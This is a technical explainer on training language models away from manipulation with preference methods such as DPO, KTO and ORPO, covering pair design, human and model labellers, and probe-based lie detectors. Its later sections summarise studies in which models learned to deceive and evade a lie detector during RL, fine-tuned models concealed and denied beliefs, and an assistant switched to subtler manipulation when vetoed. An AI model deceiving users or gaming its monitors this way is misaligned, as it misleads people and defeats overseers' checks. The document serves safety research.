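The confusion comes from two meanings of "correctly ranked". Training software usually reports reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin. A positive margin means the model has moved in the right direction from the reference. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response is more likely than the rejected one. Their paper gives a formula for the loss at which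 a pair's ranking flips. In the worked example this is 0.127. The weak run's loss of 0.313 is still well above that, so the ranking has not flipped.

Chen and colleagues trained three models with DPO on HH-RLHF. In the run they describe in most detail, which used the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the model initially ranked some pairs in the wrong order, and fewer than 10% of these had flipped by the time the loss on held-out data was lowest. Training mostly widened the margins of pairs the model already ranked correctly. Four finished chat models, including Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr, ranked only 40% to 42% of pairs correctly on another dataset.

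Length explains part of that low score. Every extra token lowers a response's log-probability, so a long honest answer can rank below a short dishonest one because of its length alone. After an adjustment for length, the four models scored 53% or 54%, barely better than chance. Chen and colleagues stress that ranking accuracy is still a poor measure of a model's quality. Early in training, it rose along with the share of the model's own responses that a judge model preferred, but later the two moved in opposite directions.

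The weights explain some of the difficulty. By the time the two answers in the worked example are equally likely, at −120 each, the margin is 2 and the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this premature satisfaction, because the training signal fades while the model still favours the wrong response. It can affect any pair in which the reference model prefers the rejected response, which was true of about 45% of pairs in a large general-purpose dataset, even with a strong reference model.

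Yuan and colleagues propose treating the reference model as neutral on such pairs. The worked example would then begin with a margin of −2 and a weight of 0.88, and the training signal would stay strong until the honest answer became as likely as the other one. The change improved scores on general instruction-following tests, but they did not test it on manipulation.

Longer training does not always solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues calculated the result of perfect DPO training. If a share α of raters prefers the chosen response, training multiplies its probability relative to the rejected one by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β). With 80% agreement and β = 0.1, that factor is 4^10, or about a million. The honest answer in the example starts out 485 million times less likely than the manipulative one, so it would still be less likely after training. Agreement would have to exceed 88% to reverse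 the order. This matters for disputed techniques such as appeals to guilt, on which raters are likely to split.

### ORPO, KTO and IPO

Several related methods change what goes into the loss. One of them, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), is motivated by a weakness of SFT. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small model on only the chosen responses from HH-RLHF, and the rejected responses also became more likely. Imitating good answers teaches a model the subject and general style, which good and bad answers share. Similarly, a model that imitates honest sales talk may also become more fluent in dishonest sales talk.

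ORPO keeps the imitation and adds a penalty:

loss = SFT loss − λ log σ(log odds(chosen) − log odds(rejected))

The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. Averaging per token keeps longer responses from being at a disadvantage. If both answers in the worked example have 100 tokens, p is 0.30 for the honest one and 0.37 for the manipulative one. The SFT loss is then 1.20 per token, and the penalty is 0.85 before multiplication by λ. Hong and colleagues used values of λ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models, so imitation accounts for most of the loss. When they repeated their small experiment with ORPO, the probability of the chosen responses rose about as much as under SFT, while the probability of the rejected ones fell.

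ORPO has no reference model, which saves memory and computing time. Without one, improving on the starting model is not enough to make the loss on a preference pair low. An experiment on propaganda compares SFT, DPO and ORPO.

KTO, which Williams and colleagues used on simulated users' ratings, takes its name from Kahneman and Tversky, two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains against losses. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed it to work without pairs. For each response, the trainer calculates how far its log-probability has moved from the reference model, a quantity r, and compares it with a baseline z. The baseline estimates how far the model has drifted overall. With equal weights on good and bad examples, the losses are

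good response: 1 − σ(β(r − z))

bad response: 1 − σ(β(z − r))

Raising the probability of everything at once therefore achieves little, because the baseline rises too. With the baseline at zero, the strong run in the worked example would give the honest answer a loss of 0.55, up from 0.50 at the start, and the manipulative answer a loss of 0.02. KTO's loss on the honest answer rises as that answer becomes less likely, while DPO's loss can still fall because it depends only on the margin between the two answers. Such declines can still happen under KTO, and Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that good and bad responses can both become less likely if the training steps are too large.

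KTO also treats hard cases differently. An example has less influence on training as r moves far from the baseline in either direction. This protects the model from mislabelled responses, but training may also neglect difficult examples that are correctly labelled. In general tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO. By default it weights good and bad examples equally, but Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that giving bad examples more weight may work better when avoiding harm is the priority, as it would be with manipulation.

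Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same pairs and reference model as DPO. Hong and colleagues describe its purpose as preventing overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely. Most datasets record a single verdict for each pair, which looks like 100% agreement. DPO can then always reduce the loss a little further by widening the gap. IPO sets a target for the gap instead:

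loss = (gap − 1/(2τ))²

The gap is DPO's margin before multiplication by β, and τ is a setting with a similar role to β. With τ = 0.1, the target gap is 5. The strong run has a gap of 38, so IPO would reduce it towards 5.

The other problems remain even with a finite target. In the worked example, a gap of 5 would leave the manipulative answer e^15 times more likely than the honest one, and the trainer would have to lower τ to 0.025 to make the two equally likely. Razin and colleagues also found likelihood displacement with IPO, as expected, since its loss depends only on the gap.

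| Method | Data | Reference model | What it raises | What it lowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Good responses | No | Good responses, and often similar bad ones | Nothing directly |
| DPO | Pairs | Yes | The chosen response relative to the rejected one, without limit | The rejected response, and sometimes the chosen one |
| IPO | Pairs | Yes | The chosen response relative to the rejected one, up to a target | The rejected response, and sometimes the chosen one |
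| ORPO | Pairs | No | The chosen response, mainly through imitation | The rejected response, through a mild penalty |
| KTO | Single responses marked good or bad | Yes | Good responses relative to the baseline | Bad responses, and good ones too if training steps are too large |

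## How chosen and rejected responses are produced

Training on preference pairs teaches a model whatever distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones, including differences the trainer never intended to teach. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* with a trivial feature, the number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, averaged 5.9 per answer before this training. The researchers built pairs whose chosen response had three headings and whose rejected response had two. SFT on the chosen responses alone lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on the pairs raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. With the labels swapped, DPO lowered the average to 1.1.

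DPO can amplify the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, moving a model far beyond both. This is useful if the difference is honesty. But if the honest responses are also slightly longer or drier, the model may become much more long-winded or much drier.

### Four pairs about one garage

Suppose the prompt gives the seller's model the details of the house, asks it to win an offer, and ends with the buyer's question about his estate car. A trainer could write any of these pairs.

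| Pair | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded by length | No. The garage is 4.2 metres long and your car is 4.8, so about 60 centimetres would stick out. Parking on the street is free, though, and the garage would hold bicycles and a workbench. The price already allows for its size. | Yes, it fits easily. |
| Confounded by tone | The garage is 4.2 metres long. A 4.8-metre car exceeds this length. | What a great question! Your lovely car will be so snug in there, and you'll adore the place! |
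| Refusal as the chosen response | I'm sorry, but I can't advise you on this purchase. | Yes, it fits easily, and your guests can park on the street for free. |
| Minimal edit | The garage is 4.2 metres long, so your car won't fit, but street parking is free and the price reflects the garage's size. Would you like to see the house on Saturday? | The garage is 5.2 metres long, so your car will fit, street parking is free and the price reflects the garage's size. Would you like to see the house on Saturday? |

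All four labels are correct, since every rejected response contains a lie and no chosen response does. But a model could satisfy the first pair by telling longer lies. The second pair discourages warmth along with dishonesty, but it does not discourage lies written in the style of a surveyor's report. The third pair trains the model to stop answering questions about garages.

In the fourth pair, the two responses have nearly the same length, tone and invitation, so the false claim is almost the only difference the model can learn from. Both responses open with "The garage is". The model gives those words the same probability in each response because the preceding text is identical, so their contributions to the DPO margin cancel exactly. The responses first differ at "4.2" and "5.2". The later words follow different text, so their contributions cancel only approximately.

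If the honest answer is always bad news, even good minimal edits may teach the model to say that cars do not fit, regardless of the garage's length. The dataset should also contain houses with long garages, where the chosen response says that the car fits and the rejected one invents a problem to steer the buyer towards a more expensive house. The prompt must also contain the true measurement, because otherwise the model cannot tell why one number is preferred to another.

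Minimal edits make the chosen and rejected responses very similar, which raises the risk of the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues found. Training might then shift probability towards a vague assurance that most cars fit.

### Rewriting one response

A trainer who needs thousands of such pairs can have a language model do the editing. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, took answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had a stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, improve their clarity, correctness and engagement with as few changes as possible. The original became the rejected response and the revision the chosen one. To target manipulation, the trainer would instead have the editing model remove only the false claim or the pressure. In principle, the editing model could also insert a manipulative tactic into an honest answer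 to produce the rejected response, but inserted manipulation may not resemble what the model being trained would write on its own.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared their revision pairs with other kinds of pairs made from the same 32,000 prompts. In one kind, GPT-4-turbo picked the better of two Llama answers. In another, GPT-4-turbo wrote a fresh answer, which counted as better than Llama's. The two responses in a pair shared 43% of their distinct tokens when one was a revision of the other, 39% when both were Llama answers, and 24% when one was a fresh GPT-4-turbo answer.

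With plain DPO, the revisions did not come out ahead. On a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the best model trained on revisions gained 0.55 percentage points, compared with 4.00 for pairs of Llama answers. Fresh GPT-4-turbo answers lowered the score by 5.00 points. The revisions won only with APO-zero, a version of the APO method that SmolLM3's developers used. Its loss is

loss = −σ(r(chosen)) + σ(r(rejected))

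where r is the implied reward, as in DPO. Under this loss, a fall in the chosen response's probability always counts against the model, however wide the gap becomes. With APO-zero, the gain from revisions was 7.65 points, and from pairs of Llama answers 4.65. On a later edition of the same test, DPO did about equally well with both kinds of pair. Minimal edits therefore seem to need a loss that protects the chosen response.

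Training on revised responses can make a model's answers longer even when the revision instruction was to change little. DPO on such revisions lengthened the model's answers by 966 characters on average, compared with 341 for DPO on pairs of Llama answers.

### Giving one model opposite instructions

Editing requires an existing response, but in *Aligning Large Language Models with Counterfactual DPO* (Butcher, 2024), the model writes both responses itself, each under a different instruction. In the house example, one instruction might be to state the garage's length honestly, and the other to secure an offer by any means, including lies. The trainer then deletes the instructions and records both responses as answers to the plain prompt. Training on these pairs with DPO teaches the model to behave by default as if it had received the good instruction. Nobody has to label the responses, because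 the instruction used to produce each one determines whether it is chosen or rejected.

Butcher tried this on Mistral-7B-Instruct, using 1,000 examples per experiment. One experiment aimed to reduce social bias, and another to stop the model from adding information not in its source text. The table shows the results without any special instruction at test time. Higher scores are better.

| Version | Instruction for the chosen response | Instruction for the rejected response | Bias test | Faithfulness to the source |
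|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 61.7% | 92.4% |
| Encouraging | Good | None | 59.4% | 94.4% |
| Discouraging | None | Bad | 66.9% | 93.3% |
| Contrastive | Good | Bad | 66.7% | 96.0% |

The encouraging version made the model slightly worse on bias, and its score on a test of common sense fell from 81.8% to 61.4%. Butcher attributes this to the model struggling to follow an abstract instruction such as "be unbiased", whereas it can easily write a biased answer on demand. The same is probably true of manipulation, since "invent a rival buyer" is a more concrete instruction than "respect the buyer's judgement". These were small experiments on one model, and most of the differences are only a few points.

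When the chosen and rejected responses are produced by giving a model opposite instructions, they may also differ in length and tone. A model told to manipulate may exaggerate, using threats and exclamation marks that make its response easy to tell from an honest answer and unlike the subtle manipulation that appears without prompting. A model with safety training may refuse the instruction to manipulate, and its refusal would then become the rejected response.

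A fourth version, instruction negation, deals with people who ask for bad behaviour. The prompt contains the bad instruction, but the chosen response is the one the model wrote when the instruction was absent. Butcher had trained a model to leave names out of news summaries, which reduced them to 0.2 per summary, but a request for full names raised the figure to 1.78. After training with instruction negation, the same request produced 0.32 names per summary. In the house example, the prompt would contain the seller's order to say that the car fits, but the chosen response would give the true length.

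### Refusals from people and from the model

Some requests cannot be fulfilled honestly. If a seller asks for a forged surveyor's report, the chosen response should be a refusal, and the trainer has to choose a source for it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, tried both sources of refusals with Index-1.9B, a small Chinese and English model from the video platform Bilibili. They first paired refusals written by people with the model's ordinary responses to unsafe requests. They then used refusals the model wrote under standing instructions to refuse, much as in Butcher's encouraging version. They adopted the second method because the human refusals had high perplexity, meaning the model assigned their words low probabilities, and training on them made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities.

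An example from Li and colleagues suggests a further reason. When the prompt asks how to create a harmful computer virus, the human-written refusal apologises and invites another question, while the model's own refusal is about computer viruses. The human-written refusal would suit any request, so a model can reduce its loss by making that text more likely in response to every prompt. Li and colleagues give no figures for the comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown.

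### Taking the best and worst of many answers

A trainer can also sample several answers to the same prompt without steering the model, score them, and keep the highest and the lowest. Li and colleagues built their pairs for creative writing from scored samples. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with six others on the same 10,000 safety prompts. The researchers trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO, then gave each one 100 harmful requests. The table shows how often GPT-4o put a response in the most harmful of five grades, averaged over the six models.

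| Chosen response | Rejected response | Most harmful grade |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own best answer | The model's own worst answer | 14% |
| Best answer from a pool of 11 models | Worst answer from the same pool | 22% |
| Preferred response in the original dataset | Other response in the original dataset | 26% |
| Best answer from six models of similar size | Worst answer from the same six | 28% |
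| GPT-4o's answer | The model's own answer | 54% |
| A larger open model's answer | The model's own answer | 55% |
| Preferred response in the original dataset | The model's own answer | 57% |

The three worst methods all paired another author's text with the model's own. With GPT-4o's answers, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could tell chosen from rejected responses almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model learned superficial signs of authorship instead of safety, but they did not identify which signs. In one model, equalising the average length of responses reduced the share of harmful responses only from 51% to 49%, and cleaning up the formatting raised it to 60%.

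Another possible explanation is that some pairs in those three methods pushed the model away from safe answers. The rejected response was whatever the model wrote, and all six models had already had some safety training, so some of the rejected responses were presumably harmless. Scoring the model's own samples makes this less likely.

The order of the top methods is less certain than the gap in safety. On a second measure, which looks for stock refusal phrases, the pool of 11 models beat the model's own samples in five of six cases and tied in the other. All seven methods gave similar results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, so a developer running only those tests would have missed the difference in safety.

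Best-and-worst sampling works only if the samples differ in how manipulative they are. If all eight answers from the seller's model contain the false claim that the car fits, the best of them is still a lie. Resampling during training helps, because a model that has improved a little will sometimes produce an honest answer to choose. The method also depends entirely on the scorer, because its scores determine which answers are chosen and rejected.

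### Pairing a strong model with a weak one

The cheapest way to label a pair of responses is to mark the one from the larger model as chosen. Geng and colleagues did this with answers from Qwen models of 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, then used the pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter model. Its average score over 11 general tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Tülu 3 had reached 63.0 from the same starting point, with answers from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o labels. GPT-4o's judgements matched the size-based labels for 80.5% of the Qwen pairs.

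The size of the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses mattered more than the quality of the chosen response, provided that response was not much worse than the model's own. Widening the gap helped up to about 0.55 points on a five-point quality scale and made little difference after that.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) built on this result in *Olmo 3*. They took chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected responses from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. They also added pairs scored by GPT-4.1. The first version of these pairs did not improve on their older data, probably because all the models generating responses were good and the responses hardly differed in quality. They then included weak models and always used the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one. On a development model, this raised the average score over nine tests from 55.4 to 57.4.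 Combining these pairs with the Qwen3 pairs gave 60.4.

Large models write longer answers, which GPT judges tend to prefer. Before filtering, the chosen response was over 500 tokens longer than the rejected one in about a fifth of the pairs. In the chat and multi-turn subsets, Ettinger and colleagues kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. The models trained on the filtered pairs scored lower in mathematics at first, but the staff almost always preferred their shorter answers. The 7-billion-parameter version also did better after the later reinforcement learning.

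These gains seem to conflict with the poor safety results for GPT-4o's answers, but the setups differ in two ways. Both responses in OLMo 3's size-based pairs come from the same Qwen family and neither comes from the model in training, so which model wrote a response may be a weaker clue to whether it was chosen. OLMo 3's pairs also mainly serve general ability, where the larger model is usually better.

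Model size is a poor guide to which response is more manipulative. A very small model may wrongly tell the buyer that his car fits because the model cannot compare 4.2 with 4.8, and rejecting that answer teaches arithmetic rather than honesty. A large model may be better at deceiving people. Training on size-based pairs also passes on any other habit that distinguishes the large model from the small one. This could be one reason why DPO made OLMo 3 more indirect with people who had behaved badly, though nobody has tested it.

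### Keeping the chosen response persuasive

If the rejected responses are written to win an offer and the chosen ones only list measurements, the model learns not to persuade. Geng and colleagues' experiment with headings suggests that the model might even become blander than any of its training examples.

A model that has learned to avoid persuasion may also hurt the buyer by leaving out good reasons to consider the house despite the garage, such as free street parking and a lower price. The same training could make a health chatbot list the effects of smoking without urging anyone to stop. A seller would probably replace such a model with one that still tries to sell, whether or not it is honest.

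The chosen response should therefore pursue the same goal as the rejected one, with similar energy but without manipulation. If the rejected response invents a rival buyer to create urgency, the chosen one can mention a real viewing tomorrow, if the prompt includes one. If the rejected response exploits how tired the children are of moving, the chosen one can point out that the school is five minutes away. Some chosen responses should be warm and some rejected ones dry, so that warmth does not predict the label.

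A refusal should be the chosen response only when the task itself is dishonest, as with the forged report. Even then, offering to help describe the garage honestly is better than a stock apology. A dataset with many refusals should also include harmless questions where the refusal is the rejected response.

### Covering the tactics, and how many pairs to make

Pairs about false measurements may do little to stop a model from threatening a buyer or making him dependent on its advice, since general safety pairs did little to improve Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot. A trainer would do well to write pairs for each of the 11 misaligned strategies, in several settings, with both subtle and crude examples.

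However, adding more pairs of one kind does not reliably improve the matching behaviour. When Ettinger and colleagues increased the share of programming prompts, OLMo 3's programming scores fell. They chose the final mixture by comparing nine candidate mixtures with a roughly even sample. Someone training a model to be less manipulative would similarly have to measure each manipulative tactic separately.

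Manipulation that builds up over a conversation is harder to cover. OLMo 3's data includes 10,000 multi-turn prompts, and the responses in each pair differ only in the last turn, so it is clear which turn the label refers to. Such a pair can teach the seller's model not to bring up the children for the fourth time if the first three mentions are already in the prompt. But those three mentions come before both the chosen and the rejected response, so the pair doesn't discourage them. The trainer could make each earlier mention the last turn of a separate pair, but it might look harmless there.

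The number of pairs varies widely. Butcher used 1,000, Wang and colleagues 10,000, Li and colleagues over 100,000, and Ettinger and colleagues 259,922 for the 7-billion-parameter chat version of OLMo 3. In Ettinger and colleagues' tests, performance on chat and logic puzzles improved up to about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then stalled or declined, while competition mathematics was still improving at that point, so they treat dataset size as a setting to tune. None of these experiments shows how many pairs it takes to reduce manipulation. The number probably depends on how many tactics the pairs cover and how cleanly each pair isolates its tactic.

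## Who or what judges a response manipulative

Even a carefully written preference pair trains the model towards the wrong behaviour if its label is wrong. The trainer already knows the label after inserting a lie into one response or instructing a model to tell one, but this covers only the kinds of manipulation the trainer thought of. To decide which response is worse in other pairs, the trainer can use human raters, a judge model with written rules, a classifier trained on earlier human labels, or a detector that reads a model's internal activity.

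### Three labellers on the same conversations

*ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) compared people, judge models and trained classifiers on the same set of conversations. Three language models wrote the conversations, each between a chatbot and a user. In most, the chatbot was told to use one of seven manipulative tactics, and in the rest it was told only to be persuasive or helpful. Seven people rated the conversations, and their average ratings became the reference answers.

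The table shows how well people agreed with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and what share of the positive cases two automatic labellers found. The labellers were Gemini 2.5 Pro, which worked from written definitions, and a small classifier that the researchers had trained on the human labels.

| Tactic | Human agreement | Found by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Found by the classifier |
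|---|---|---|---|
| Peer pressure | 0.59 | 70% | 49% |
| Intensifying a fear | 0.40 | 91% | 78% |
| Gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement) | 0.38 | 57% | 80% |
| Doing a favour to create an obligation | 0.29 | 44% | 21% |
| Emotional blackmail | 0.24 | 49% | 51% |
| Guilt-tripping | 0.23 | 64% | 70% |
| Negging (making people feel bad about themselves) | 0.17 | 71% | 64% |
| Manipulation of any kind | 0.61 | 96% | 83% |

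People agreed fairly well on whether a chatbot was manipulative but poorly on most of the individual tactics. Alpha can understate agreement when nearly all cases get the same label, and a measure that allows for this put agreement on manipulation of any kind at 0.80. Gemini's 96% is less impressive than it looks, because most of the conversations were manipulative and a judge that flagged every conversation would have scored 100%.

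Gemini was the best judge model. The others missed roughly half of the tactics that people had marked. Gemini scored 0.62 on F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, and the classifier, a smaller model trained on a few hundred conversations, scored 0.61. However, the researchers tested the classifier on the same kind of conversation it was trained on, so it might do worse on the output of a different chatbot.

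Gemini found 91% of the appeals to fear, but raters found the tactic in fewer than half of the conversations it flagged for it. In training, such a false alarm could make a fair warning about car thefts the rejected response in a preference pair.

### Human raters

Low agreement between annotators is common in this field. In *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five students marked dialogues as manipulative or not, and their agreement was 0.43 on a similar scale. They found anger and shaming fairly easy to label, but accusation, denial and feigned innocence hard.

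Asking people to rank responses does not necessarily make them agree on which are more manipulative. In *But what is your honest answer?* (2025), people ranked answers to 130 questions by how manipulative they were, and agreement was only 0.20. Leaving out four ambiguous categories of question raised it to 0.23. This weakens the case for preference pairs, which assumes that people can compare two answers even when they cannot define manipulation.

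Disagreement also weakens training directly. With β = 0.1, perfect DPO training shifts the model towards the honest answer by a factor of a million at 80% agreement, but by a factor of only 58 at 60%.

Comparing responses in pairs avoids the problem of people using rating scales differently. In *CogManip* (2026), some annotators gave dialogues total manipulation scores anywhere from 0 to 120, and even annotators in the same group had different habits. The researchers had to rescale each person's scores before comparing them. Neither ranking nor rescaling corrects a bias that raters share, such as a preference for validation.

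### Judge models with written rules

A judge model applies the same instructions to every response and does well on clear cases. Akbulut and colleagues gave their judge model definitions and examples of eight manipulative cues. It was 94.8% accurate on clear positive and negative examples chosen by experts, but only 57.3% accurate on a harder set in which two people had labelled each response.

The hard set does not show which labeller was wrong. Experts reviewed a small sample of it, and their agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with the lay raters, the latter slightly worse than chance. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge had captured a more stable version of the cues, but 0.15 is also very low. The hard cases were ones that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so the test could not reveal manipulation that both versions missed.

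Judge models seem to agree better with people when they apply narrow rules. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators and a judge model decided whether each of 90 responses broke one specific rule. The judge's agreement with the annotators was 0.71, close to the annotators' 0.76 agreement with each other. *CogManip* used a broad total score instead, and the correlation between the judge and the human raters was 0.459 over 1,680 dialogues. At that correlation, one set of scores accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other, though the paper calls the result strong evidence that the judge is reliable.

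Older judge models often labelled harmless text manipulative. When *MentalManip* (2024) tested models on 899 harmless film dialogues, GPT-4 Turbo called about 35% of them manipulative, and Llama-2-13B about 98%. A model trained on labels like these would learn to avoid ordinary persuasion.

### Detectors that read internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input instead of the text. It takes little compute to run, and it might detect something that isn't apparent from the wording. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained probes on about 100 invented conversations per category. The probes did about as well as a prompted model, or better, at identifying whether persuasion had succeeded and whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility.

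The evidence on persuasion strategies is weaker than the evidence on persuasion success. GPT-4 and a human annotator had an agreement score of only 0.33 on the strategy labels, so the researchers instead measured how closely the probes matched GPT-4's labels. The probes also covered persuasion in general, without separating honest appeals from manipulative ones.

Lie detectors have had more testing. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. They compared models prompted to lie with 13 models fine-tuned to conceal something. One of the fine-tuned models, for example, used its belief about the user's gender when translating into French but denied having one.

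Three detectors that used internal activity or token probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on the prompted lies. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly accepted, so 0.5 is chance. On the trained lies, their medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had used only models whose reasoning revealed the lie.

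Cooney and colleagues also re-examined a well-known earlier probe. Its developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. After Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in the released code, it caught 73.2% of lies.

Even a perfect lie detector would miss much manipulation. The seller's model can keep mentioning the buyer's tired children without saying anything false. Training a probe to detect manipulation in general would require examples labelled by people or judge models.

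### When the errors lean one way

Suppose a trainer has 100 pairs of responses about the garage, with one honest response in each pair. The other response is a crude lie in 80 pairs and a subtle distraction, such as bringing up the children, in 20. One labeller mislabels a random fifth of each kind. Another labels every crude pair correctly but prefers the distraction in all 20 subtle pairs, because it is warmer and nothing about it looks wrong.

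Both labellers are 80% accurate. The first prefers the honest response four times out of five against either kind of manipulation, so training works against both. The second labeller's judgments lead training to discourage the lie but reward the distraction. If the second labeller had rated the subtle pairs as equal and the trainer had dropped them, training would have had little effect on the distraction. Similarly, Williams and colleagues' booking assistant switched from lies to subtler discouragement when a judge vetoed some of its responses.

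There is some evidence that judge models miss subtler manipulation more often. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2025) collected 401 prompts, each with a harmful and a safe response, and asked six language models whether the harmful one was safe. The six models scored between 71.8% (Qwen-2.5-72B) and 89.7% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), while a simpler baseline classifier scored 65.2%.

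All six did worst on "autonomy harm", which covers responses that undermine a person's ability to choose. They recognised 71.4% of these on average, compared with 84.3% of responses that risked physical injury. In one autonomy example, a user asks to review the options before subscribing, and the response immediately enrols them in a plan that costs $49.99 a month after the first month. In another case, Gemini 2.0 Flash at first accepted a response that pressed users with tight deadlines, on the grounds that some urgency can motivate people.

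Doubtful reference labels may explain part of the gap, since the experts also agreed least about autonomy harm (0.58, compared with 0.79 for physical harm). Each of the two categories had only 56 examples. The main score covers only harmful responses, so a model that labelled everything harmful would have scored 100%. The six models date from 2024, and current ones may do better. Still, anyone using a judge model to label pairs should measure its misses separately for each tactic, because overall accuracy would not distinguish the two labellers in the garage example.

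### Training with a lie detector in the labelling step

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies what happens when labellers reward every lie they fail to notice. Its dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples. Each contains background information for an AI assistant, a user's question, a truthful answer, and a deceptive answer that the background directly contradicts. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children. When the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, the truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

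Cundy and Gleave imagined two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers prefer a lie if they do not notice it, while expensive ones check the facts and prefer the truth. A detector selects which responses go to the expensive labellers. The researchers trained it on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using correct labels for 5% of the examples.

For the rest of the data, they simulated the labellers with fixed rewards of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an undetected lie beats the truth in about 73% of pairs. A detected lie should beat it in about 12%, although the paper gives 5%. The detector had no other role in training.

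Such a scheme is attractive because it saves money. Suppose a tenth of 120,000 responses are lies and the trainer can afford 18,000 expensive checks. If the trainer chooses which responses to check at random, the average lie receives a reward of about 1.5, more than a truthful response does. If the trainer chooses them using a detector that catches 80% of lies, the average lie receives −0.4.

Cundy and Gleave then trained the Llama model on these labels using either DPO or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of RL that compares the scores of several answers to the same prompt. Like other on-policy methods, GRPO trains the model on its own current responses. They then used GPT-4o to count the deceptive answers, and its labels matched human labels 91% of the time. The original model was deceptive in about 22% of its answers. The table shows results for three of the trained models.

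| Training method | Lies caught by the detector | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the rate of deception depended sharply on the detector's sensitivity, the share of lies it catches. When sensitivity was below about 70% to 75%, the model usually came to deceive in more than 85% of its answers, and the detector used in labelling missed nearly all of these lies. When sensitivity was above 90%, the model was mostly honest. With DPO, deception rose gradually as sensitivity fell but stayed below 25% at realistic sensitivities.

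Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO scores many of the model's own answers, whereas DPO trains on one fixed pair per question. With DPO, the model roughly learned how often the labels favoured lies, which was in about a fifth of the pairs at 82% sensitivity.

The penalty for diverging from the reference model also affected deception under GRPO. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one (β below 0.05) left about 90% of answers deceptive and undetected. The penalty made much less difference with a detector that caught about 91%. Under DPO, with a detector of roughly that sensitivity, deception stayed below 10% whatever the value of β. The penalty helps only if the reference model is honest, as it mostly was here after SFT on the chosen answers.

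Two further results suggest caution. When the researchers gave GRPO a more accurate reward model, they needed a more sensitive detector to make the trained model honest. They also tried accepting the detector's verdict without expensive review, which would save 48,600 checks in their main setting. This worked about as well as reviewing it when the detector's sensitivity was 80% to 90%. Above 90%, false alarms became common and one model turned out much more deceptive.

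These figures come from one dataset with simulated labellers, and the exact thresholds would probably differ elsewhere. Every lie contradicted a fact in the prompt, which makes it easier to recognise than a selective truth or false urgency. The detector was also used on the same kind of examples it was trained on. The corrected figure of 73.2% for the earlier probe is close to the point where GRPO went wrong, and detectors do even worse on trained lies.

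The DPO result may also be more favourable than a trainer should expect. The researchers added an SFT term and an allowance for wrong labels to the loss, and did not train the model on labelled samples of its own responses. A trainer who repeatedly samples new answers, labels them with a detector and applies DPO again would bring back some of the exploration. Cundy and Gleave did not test this.

### Updating the detector during training

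A probe trained on the original model may stop working as training changes the model's internal activity. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, found that DPO with a probe in the training loop preserved the probe's accuracy better than methods based on an ordinary classifier. Training a new probe afterwards restored high accuracy, so keeping a varied collection of probes added little benefit.

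*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trains the model directly on probe scores instead of preference labels. Fixed probes were a poor training signal because their scores improved while the harmful behaviour remained. Probes that the researchers kept updating made a 14-billion-parameter model more honest under pressure. In separate experiments on harmful requests, these updated probes gave a better balance of safety and general ability than DPO with a similar amount of data. Newly trained probes could still detect the unwanted property afterwards. The experiments covered harmful requests and lying, for which labelled examples already existed, but not manipulation by true statements.

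## Experiments that train models away from propaganda and flattery

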